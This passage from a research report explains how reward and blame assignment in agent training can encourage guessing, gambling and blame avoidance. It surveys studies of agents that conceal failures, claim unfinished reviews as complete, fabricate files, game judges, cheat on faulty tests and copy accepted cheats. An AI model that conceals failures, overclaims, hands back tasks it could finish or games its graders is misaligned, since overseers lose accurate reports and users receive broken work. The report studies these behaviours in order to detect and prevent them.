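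Group-relative scores can have a similar effect without a pass mark. Suppose a safe tool always returns 0.5, while a risky one returns 1 in 90% of runs and −20 in the rest, for an average of −1.1. In a group of two runs, one with each tool, the better run scores +1 and the worse run −1, however far apart their rewards are. The risky tool has the better run in 90% of these groups, so its score averages +0.8. Larger groups preserve more of the difference in rewards, but they still limit how much a single terrible result can count.

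### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

Right-or-wrong grading rewards another kind of gamble. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, compared with none for declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

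Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

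A benchmark doesn't train a model, so this argument depends partly on developers choosing models and training methods that raise benchmark scores. Training can also encourage guessing directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that group-relative training on mathematics questions gives no reward for declining. Suppose a model declines four times and guesses four times. If every guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and nothing changes. If one guess happens to be right, it scores +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts, including the four in which the model declined, scores −0.38, so the model learns to guess more.

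Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so a 90% target means a 9-point penalty. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is above t. Their later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state their scoring rule "open rubric" evaluations.

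Models may not follow a rule just because the prompt states it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) notes that the four leading models in the later paper declined more often as the target rose but, at targets of 75% and 90%, still did worse than a model that declined everything would have. Moon also tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. A model that often declines may therefore be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the penalty for a mistake.

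Training models to follow the target has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on targets of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at a 30% target, although a lower target should have led it to answer more. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which scored higher than it would have by always declining, even at a target it had not seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures to lost training signals and an unstable reward scale, and reports good calibration after correcting both. Under the formula, moving the target from 90% to 99% raises the penalty from 9 points to 99, which could explain the instability.

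A model may invent a fact because it cannot retrieve the real one, or because training has rewarded it for always answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Their proof shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that reward.

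### Losses too rare to see

A loss may also be missing from the credit because it has not happened yet. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run, there is an 82% chance that it never happens in 200 runs (0.999²⁰⁰). Suppose a tool earns 1 point in an ordinary run but loses 2,000 in a disaster, for an average of about −1 per run. Among agents that each train on 200 runs, about 82% encounter no disaster, so the tool earns 1 point in every run they train on. Another 16% encounter exactly one disaster and an average of −9, about nine times the true average loss. These errors cancel over many agents, but most agents become far too confident in the tool and a few become far too cautious. An agent needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of encountering at least one disaster.

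An agent that overrates the tool keeps choosing it, which eventually leads to a disaster that corrects the overconfidence. However, the disaster may happen after training has ended. Even if it happens during training, group-relative scoring can hide its size. When seven of eight runs succeed equally well, the eighth scores −2.65 whether it failed harmlessly or destroyed the database.

### Which way the error goes

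One comparison predicts the direction in most of these cases. Suppose an action succeeds with probability p, a success is worth 1 and a failure really costs L, but training treats a failure as if it cost C. Then

true value = p − (1 − p) × L

average credit = p − (1 − p) × C

Training undervalues the risky action and favours caution if C is larger than L, and overvalues it and favours gambling if C is smaller. This changes the choice only when the safe option's value lies between the risky action's true value and its average credit. In the earlier example, these were 0.6 and 0.4, so training wrongly favoured a safe option worth 0.5, but it would still have correctly favoured the risky action over a safe option worth 0.3.

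Discarding failed runs or never encountering a disaster makes C too small, while a lopsided penalty makes it too large. The hot stove effect is a sampling problem, because the agent may never try a good option again after one failure. A pass mark can encourage either caution or gambling, depending on how close the agent already is to passing.

The same agent can be too cautious about one kind of failure and gamble on another. The third export tool works 95% of the time but very occasionally corrupts the customer database. Counting that harm, it is worth 0.85, compared with 0.90 for tool A. If the corruption never occurs during training, the third tool looks better by 0.05. Subtracting 0.5 for every ordinary failure increases this apparent advantage to 0.075. Penalizing visible failures more heavily therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the tool that can corrupt the database.

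### Risk attitudes of current models

Researchers have measured how much risk language models take but have not established that credit assignment causes it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 people. The tasks were flying a simulated drone, sorting emergency patients by urgency and investing money. Each model and person rated how dangerous a situation was, and the researchers measured how boldly they acted at a given level of perceived danger.

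Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. All six fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. The drone results should be read with some caution because participants rated the danger after the flight, when the outcome could have influenced their ratings. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback averages out the variety in people's attitudes, but they acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot show whether the differences between models come from training data, architecture or rewards.

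Among older OpenAI models, later ones tended to gamble more. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, choose 90 times between a certain payoff and a gamble with even odds. GPT-4o gambled more than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 gambled more than both, at about the same rate as a sample of 747 people. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, while a separate measure of risk aversion did not change significantly. A player maximising the average payoff would have gambled on 55% of the trials, so more gambling was not necessarily worse. The models differed in many ways besides their rewards, so the cause of the trend is unclear.

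Comparing one model at different stages of training removes some of those differences. Moon compared four families of open models before and after training on preferences between pairs of answers. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. But preference training is not the same as giving credit for lucky results, and it also improved the models' scores on short questions whose prompt offered partial credit for declining to answer.

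Researchers would have to train copies of one model under different credit rules and compare their later choices to trace a risk attitude to credit. Che and colleagues came closest when they changed how training scored uncertainty and observed the effect on the models' willingness to answer. They did not examine whether a model that had learned to decline questions also became more cautious with tools, money or patients.

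## Learning to make late steps look blameless

When a judge blames the end of a run for mistakes made near the beginning, an agent can reduce its blame by making better early decisions or by making its last step look better. How strongly training favours each option depends on how it turns the judge's scores into credit.

### A careful decision or a defensible report

Suppose an agent prepares an export and then writes a report on the run. Careful preparation succeeds 80% of the time and hasty preparation 50%. At first the agent does each half the time, so 35% of its runs fail. A judge assigns blame only when a run fails, putting 0.2 on the preparation and 0.8 on the report. If the report sounds thorough and gives a plausible reason for the failure, the judge halves the report's share to 0.4. The report's wording doesn't affect whether the export works.

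If training gives each step only its own score, an agent that starts with even odds of preparing carefully and of writing a defensible report will learn the second faster than the first. Careful preparation prevents 30 failures in 100 runs, and each failure lowers the preparation score by 0.2, so care adds an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per run. A defensible report raises the report score by 0.4 in each failed run. At even odds, 35% of runs fail, so it adds an average of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 per run. Even if the agent always prepared carefully, 20% of runs would still fail and a defensible report would add 0.08 per run, which is more than care does.

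When training uses the return-to-go, the return for the preparation step includes the blame on both steps. With plain reports, the total penalty for a failure is 1, and careful preparation gains 0.30, its true value. Once the agent writes defensible reports, the penalty falls to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and careful preparation gains only 0.18. If training deducts 0.2 for the extra time that careful preparation takes, care is worthwhile at 0.30 but not at 0.18. An agent that then switches to hasty preparation fails in half of its runs, which raises the value of a defensible report from 0.14 to 0.20.

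A judge might instead have to assign the same total blame after every failure. A defensible report then moves 0.4 of the blame from the report step to the preparation step. Under return-to-go, the preparation step is still assigned a total blame of 1, so care is still worth 0.30. Shifting the blame still saves the report step 0.14, so the agent also learns to write defensible reports.

| How training assigns credit | Value of care with plain reports | Value of care with defensible reports | Value of a defensible report |
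|---|---|---|---|
| Each step gets its own score | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Return-to-go, wording reduces total blame | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Return-to-go, wording only shifts blame | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The policy learns to make late steps look blameless only if their wording can influence the judge. If a program tested the exported file and every step received the result as its score, writing a defensible report would not raise the score on average.

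Some judges blame early steps instead, as Naagarajan and Streif found. Reversing the shares in the example puts 0.8 of the blame on the preparation and 0.2 on the report. With separate scores, the agent then gains 0.24 from care and only 0.035 from a defensible report, so it mostly learns to prepare well. But real mistakes at the end go almost uncorrected. If an agent prepared well and then gave up for no good reason, giving up would receive only a fifth of the blame, and the sound preparation would receive the rest. If the judge also responds to how early steps look, the agent may learn to write impressive plans instead of impressive reports.

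### Five ways to avoid blame

The same reasoning predicts several behaviours in agents whose judges concentrate on late steps.

- The agent stops early. Every further step is another chance to make a visible mistake, and a run that ends before the export contains no failed export.
- The agent hands the task back to the user. Suppose the judge gives the last step 0.3 blame for handing back, and the agent would fail half of the time if it continued. Continuing brings an average blame of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent hands back a task that it could have finished half of the time.
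- The agent adds checks for show, such as rerunning a test that it knows will pass.
- The agent blames its tools, describing a mistake of its own as an outage or a permissions problem.
- The agent reports success or leaves the failure out. If the judge believes the report, the last step escapes all of its 0.8 blame, which is worth 0.28 per run at a failure rate of 35%. That is twice the value of a defensible report that admits the failure.

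Most of these behaviors have a useful counterpart. A late check is useful if its result can change what the agent does next or what the user knows. An agent that opens the exported file and tries again if it is empty might rescue half of its failed runs. An agent that hands a task back because the next command could delete customer data may be right to stop. Replaying runs without a check can show whether it is useful. If neither the success rate nor the accuracy of the report changes, the check was only for show.

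A simpler test is to change the report and leave the run unchanged. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) does this for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. It replaces only the content of the final report in recorded runs and recalculates the benchmark score, which separates what the agent achieved from what it reported. Similarly, showing a judge the same failed run with a plain report and then with a defensible one would measure how much blame the wording removes.

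### Agents that conceal failures

Agents often fail to report that something went wrong. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not properly complete. The paper takes the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide problems from their superiors, and uses it for any final report that makes a run look more successful than the full record does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

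In one set of tasks, agents had to answer a question from a file, but the tool for reading it was broken. On average, they answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average was 76.4%. In a third set of tasks, the file was unreadable but a similarly named file was in the same folder. Agents silently used the other file in 53.6% of cases.

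In the remaining tasks, agents had to download a document, which was impossible, and usually do something else afterwards. When the agents had no download tool, they failed to mention the missing download in 72% of cases, and in 22% they wrote a fake file and passed it off as the real one. When the document did not exist, ten of the models concealed the failure in 42.5% to 82.5% of cases, while GPT-5 never concealed it. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

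The instructions accounted for part of the concealment. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a problem. Removing this requirement lowered the concealment rate from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced concealment, but the three models tested still concealed failures in 25% to 50% of cases.

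These tasks contained deliberate obstacles. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) instead tested 12 newer models on file reviews they could have completed, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, it did not disclose the gap. The combined rate of these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

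Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of files read but did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce these false claims, so Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review demanding. The rates therefore do not apply to agent work in general.

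The results fit the predictions about stopping early and reporting success, but there is less evidence that agents blame their tools to protect themselves. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports that agents attributed poor results to their settings or to insufficient training time instead of questioning their approach. One agent said its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. *ResearchGym* explains this behavior as overconfidence, which an agent can have without trying to escape blame.

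### Threats and rewards

If agents conceal failures to avoid blame, threatening them with consequences might make them conceal more. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions of a task had the same facts, tools and materials, but one added a possible reason to deceive. The reason could be pressure (such as a warning that the agent might be replaced if it missed a deadline), an incentive (such as a better ranking), an opportunity (such as a checker that never looked at the evidence), or a conflict between honesty and another instruction.

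When inducements were added, the average rate of deception across nine models rose from 10% to 51% in tasks that used tools, from 10% to 37% in coding tasks, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks with several stages. Models that were honest without inducements did not always stay honest. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%. Claude Fable 5 judged the runs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

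Threats had less effect than rewards. In the tool tasks, every kind of inducement increased deception in every model, but incentives produced the highest rate in eight of the nine models and pressure the lowest in seven. This is weak evidence against an explanation based on blame, because a threat in a prompt differs from blame during training, and a model trained to avoid blame need not react strongly to the word "penalty". Training responds only to differences in credit, so avoiding a penalty of 1 has the same effect as gaining a reward of 1.

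Adding more inducements sometimes reduced deception. Going from one inducement to four lowered Claude Opus 5's deception rate from 58.7% to 19.3%, while open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combination made the invitation to deceive easier to recognise. Some of the deception in the benchmark may also be obedience to instructions. In one example of a conflict, a department tells the agent to preserve an earlier conclusion that the evidence no longer supports.

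Deception was less common where someone could easily check the work. With inducements, the rate was 37% in software engineering, where tests can expose a false claim, and over 70% in medicine, law and finance. A model that had learned to make work look good where a judge could not verify it would show this pattern, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

### Reports from developers

According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the same behaviour in a run where the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when it had not been.

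The problem seems to be decreasing in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training runs in which the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared across models, this was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases. The percentages are much lower than those from benchmarks built to provoke misleading reports, partly because these runs were ordinary training tasks.

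OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading, so the comparison cannot show which change made the reports more honest.

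### What might cause misleading reports

The benchmarks show what agents do, but not whether they learned it from misplaced blame, because none of these studies trained agents under different rules for assigning blame. Several other causes could produce the same reports.

One possible cause is that training gives the whole run a single score and does not judge individual steps. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false report earns full reward, and training credits every step that led to it. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible and add that graders may mark a report down for admitting that work is incomplete. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been too easy. If a model always did the work it reported during training, doing the work and saying so would always be rewarded together. The difference would appear only later, when the work became tedious.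 Guo and colleagues propose that models learn to sound helpful and complete, and that a brief error message from a tool is too weak a signal to override the habit.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change but still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Either the training did not carry over from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or the original grading was not the only cause.

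The evidence is better for the more general claim that mistaken rewards can spread bad habits. Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use tasks showed a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded models that guessed one. In new tasks with the same obstacle, every production model tested tried to guess the login in every run. But Anthropic did not compare these models with copies trained without the faulty tasks, and guessing a password is different from disguising a failure.

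A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks with the same total blame. The first copy's judge would put most of the blame on late steps, the second's would put most of it on early steps, and the third's would not see the outcome. If the calculation above is right, the first copy should write more defensible reports after failures and, under separate scores, take less care early on. Retesting each copy with an accurate judge of the reports would show how much of the effect depends on the wording going unchecked.

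### People who have to justify themselves

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, who can be held accountable for their results or for how they reached a decision. In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking under fairly specific conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how the decision is made, and not have revealed its own views. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision tend to defend it.

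The agent writes the final report in the two-step task at such a point. It has already prepared the export, so nothing it writes can improve that decision, but the wording can still affect the blame. A judge that scores the preparation before seeing the result is closer to the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

Experiments give some support for judging people by their process. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who had to justify how they decided were less inclined to put more money into a failing product than people accountable for results. However, Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported in 2011 that accountability for the process improved judgements in simple tasks, where each clue contributes separately to the answer, but not in complex ones, where the clues interact.

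In some settings, accountability for results works better. Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. They reported in 2017 that people accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and that the gap grew over time. Forecasters accountable for process were better at sharing useful knowledge, and combining the two kinds of accountability preserved some of both benefits.

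The tournament suited judging by results because forecasters answered many questions, so luck could average out, and no explanation could change a score once the event had happened. An agent lacks both protections if it rarely meets the same decision twice and its judge reads its final report. The comparison with people is also limited, because people can foresee that they will have to justify themselves and change their behaviour at once, while a policy can acquire a defensive style merely because that style happened to be blamed less.

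### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, so the model gains nothing by making itself look good. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit a shortcut without losing reward.

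In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a percentage of all answers, including those that followed their instructions. If the model misbehaved 40% of the time, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. Most of the unconfessed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

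OpenAI also tested an easily fooled judge by using a weak model to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher but became less accurate. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiment was small, and the company calls the method a proof of concept.

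Confessions would make the two-step problem easier to detect without removing its cause. A defensible main report would still save 0.14 per run, and care would still lose value under return-to-go. The agent might confess that it had prepared hastily, but only if it recognised this as a fault. Developers would then be tempted to use the confession to shift blame back to the preparation. That would penalise honesty again, because an agent that admitted to haste would receive more blame for its first step than one that kept quiet.

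Outcome bias could also affect the judge that scores a confession. Suppose the agent prepared carefully and the export failed by chance. An honest confession would say that the agent had done nothing wrong. A judge that blamed the agent for every failure might score this as evasive and teach the agent to admit to mistakes it did not make. OpenAI's summary does not report a test of this, but models can make false admissions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model confessed to four traits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. None of these models had received confession training, so the result is only a reason to check confessions against the record of the run.

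The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training for one could alter the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter cannot change how the agent acts, so it cannot make the agent worse at its task, but it also cannot teach the agent to take more care with its first step.

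## How judge bias combines with hacking the judge

Without doing better work, an agent can raise the score a judge gives it by polishing the last step, making the whole run look more competent, or making a failure pass for a success. Whether these tricks raise the score more than good decisions do depends on what the judge bases the score on.

### What a policy gains from each part of the score

Suppose a judge's score for a run is a weighted sum:

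score = w_R × R + w_A × A + w_Q × Q

R is the result as the judge understands it, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A is how competent the work looks, from 0 to 1. Q is the real quality of the decisions, measured here as the chance of success given what the agent knew. The weights add up to 1, and an ideal judge would put all the weight on Q.

In the export task, careful preparation raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, so it adds 0.3 to Q and, on average, 0.3 to R. Suppose polishing the log and the report adds 0.5 to A and changes nothing else. The average gain is then (w_R + w_Q) × 0.3 from careful preparation and w_A × 0.5 from polishing.

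If developers hide the result, the judge has to rely more on appearance (A) and quality (Q). A judge that could recognise quality perfectly would shift all of the result's weight to Q, but a less capable one would shift some of it to A. The weights assumed in the table are 0.6 for the result, 0.1 for appearance and 0.3 for quality when the judge sees a result, and 0 for the result, 0.4 for appearance and 0.6 for quality when it does not. The table shows the gain from faking for an agent that prepares hastily.

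| What the judge sees | Gain from care | Gain from polish | Gain from faking success | Effect of luck on one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified result | 0.27 | 0.05 | none | 0.6 |
| No result | 0.18 | 0.20 | none | 0 |
| A result reported by an honest agent | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| A result reported by an agent that always claims success | 0.09 | 0.05 | already gained | 0 |

A judge that sees a verified result is hard to sway with polish, which raises the score less than a fifth as much as care does. But luck then affects the credit the policy receives, because the same decision scores 0.6 higher when it ends well. Hiding the result removes the effect of luck but makes polish raise the score slightly more than care. Averaging over many runs can cancel out luck, but not a preference for polished work. Whether polish outscores care depends on the assumed weights. If the outcome-blind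 judge gave appearance a weight of only 0.3 and quality 0.7, care would add 0.21 to the score and polish 0.15.

Appearance can be a reasonable clue to quality at first, when good work and good write-ups tend to go together. Training weakens that link because the agent can improve the write-up without improving the work. A judge that scores ordinary runs accurately may therefore be inaccurate on runs from a policy trained to get high scores from it.

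The worst combination is a judge that scores by the result but learns the result only from the agent's report. An agent that prepares hastily fails half of the time, so claiming success every time adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to its expected score, more than it would gain from preparing carefully. Once it always claims success, careful preparation affects only Q and is worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The score no longer depends on what happened to the export, so luck no longer affects it either.

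### What one false success is worth

A judge that scores every step can multiply the reward for faking success. Suppose it adds 0.1 to each step's score when it rates the run as successful. In a 20-step run, a faked success that the judge accepts then earns an extra 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. If the result itself earns 1 point, the bias raises the reward for faking it from 1 point to 3.

Judge bias can make a risky hack worthwhile. Suppose an honest failure earns nothing, an undetected fake earns 1 point without the bias and 3 with it, and automatic checks catch half of all fakes and deduct 2 points for each one caught. Without the bias, faking earns an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so training discourages it. The bias raises that average to 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, so training encourages faking.

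The extra credit also reaches the steps that prepared the fake. If the agent weakened a check at step 3 so that a bad export would pass, the return-to-go for that step is 1 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.8, compared with 1.1 for the last step. A judge that classifies the run as successful may rate the weakened check as a sensible simplification. Honest steps in the same run also gain credit. A lucky success earns the same extra points but, unlike a fake that works, can't be repeated at will.

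Developers can limit the damage by fixing the total credit a judge may give. In *CriticSearch*, for example, the turns labeled Good in a run share one unit of credit, so a longer run doesn't earn more. Averaging the step scores has a similar effect. A fake would still earn credit, but the amount would no longer grow with the length of the run.

Models can also learn to hack by imitating hacked runs that were mistaken for good ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Khalifa and colleagues had six models imitate recorded solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the recordings contained hacking, yet two of the six models began to hack within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true performance levelled off. Selecting the recordings by their true reward removed the hacking learned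 from imitation.

### Policies trained against model judges

A process reward model scores each step of a solution from the question and the steps so far, so it is an outcome-blind judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with such scores as the only reward. With one process reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

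Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the scorer was rewarding. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording but was not necessarily due to better reasoning, since they describe the trained model's solutions as elaborate but flawed. Appearance in the weighted score therefore has to include plausible-looking mathematics as well as style.

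They also used a scorer designed to find the first wrong step. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write an inoffensive opening sentence and no mathematics, so there was nothing for the scorer to mark wrong. An agent that stops early to avoid blame exploits the same weakness. The problems were very hard for such a small model, and it could rarely earn reward by solving them, so these results may exaggerate the danger on easier tasks.

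Judges that grade complete answers can also fail. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail judge, and that the model collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. In most of the collapsed runs, the model ended up giving empty answers, which the judge accepted, and it settled into this behavior within about 170 steps. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses cut its average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

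Whether a policy exploits a judge's bias depends partly on whether it finds that bias. In another study in the review, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. The policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely connected to the task.

More accurate judges help, but they can't make up for a bad list of criteria. *VerifyBench* reports that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with judges that checked answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges that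 weren't given the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

A verified result can protect against a weak scorer, as the weighted score implies. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a step scorer as the main reward, a small model learned to hack it, and the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They avoided this by using the scorer only when every attempt in a group had failed. These experiments trained models on single answers, so they don't show how quickly an agent on long tasks would find a judge's weaknesses.

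### Judges that check for themselves

One possible defence is to give the judge tools to check claimed results. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could read an agent's whole run, execute code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged the same runs with and without a note stating that a domain expert had reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. When the original verdict was correct, and the note therefore false, the judges still reversed up to 40% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

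In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but after reading a note, it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run.

The judge had often already settled the question before it deferred to the expert, although deferring can be reasonable when an expert may have noticed something else. Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each harmful reversal with the judge's original assessment. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. The smaller judges also invented support for the note or stopped investigating at the first sign that agreed with it.

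When they took more steps to investigate, the two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often and the two open-weight judges changed theirs less often. All four correlations were weak. Difficult cases may take more steps and also be easier to overturn, so the pattern does not show that checking made any judge worse.

An agent's own claim of success could have a similar influence. When Brown and colleagues inserted the note among the agent's messages, it had about half as much effect as in the judge's instructions. Confident wording worked better than hedged wording, but even a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. The judges were usually easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. The exception was software repair, where the records often contained passing tests the agent had run. An agent might therefore persuade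 a judge most easily when its claim comes with a test too weak to expose the fault.

The experiment measured bias in judges and did not train any agents. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them, and they also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

### Accepted cheats as examples for other agents

A false success can spread without training if other agents see that the system accepted it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. The models' weights stayed fixed across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

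When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid changed only the label on the cheat to separate the effect of acceptance from the effect of seeing a working method. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so acceptance mattered, but most agents still copied the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Detecting a hack may not stop it from spreading if the record remains visible.

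The habit sometimes carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the full conversation.

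Cheating also spread without any label. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Training on runs from an affected team could make the habit permanent, because every accepted cheat would earn credit, but Vaid did not test this.

### MONA: reward the forecast

If agents can exploit results, developers could stop rewarding early steps for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, an overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training then treats the step as a complete run of its own. Instead of the return-to-go, the step receives only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval:

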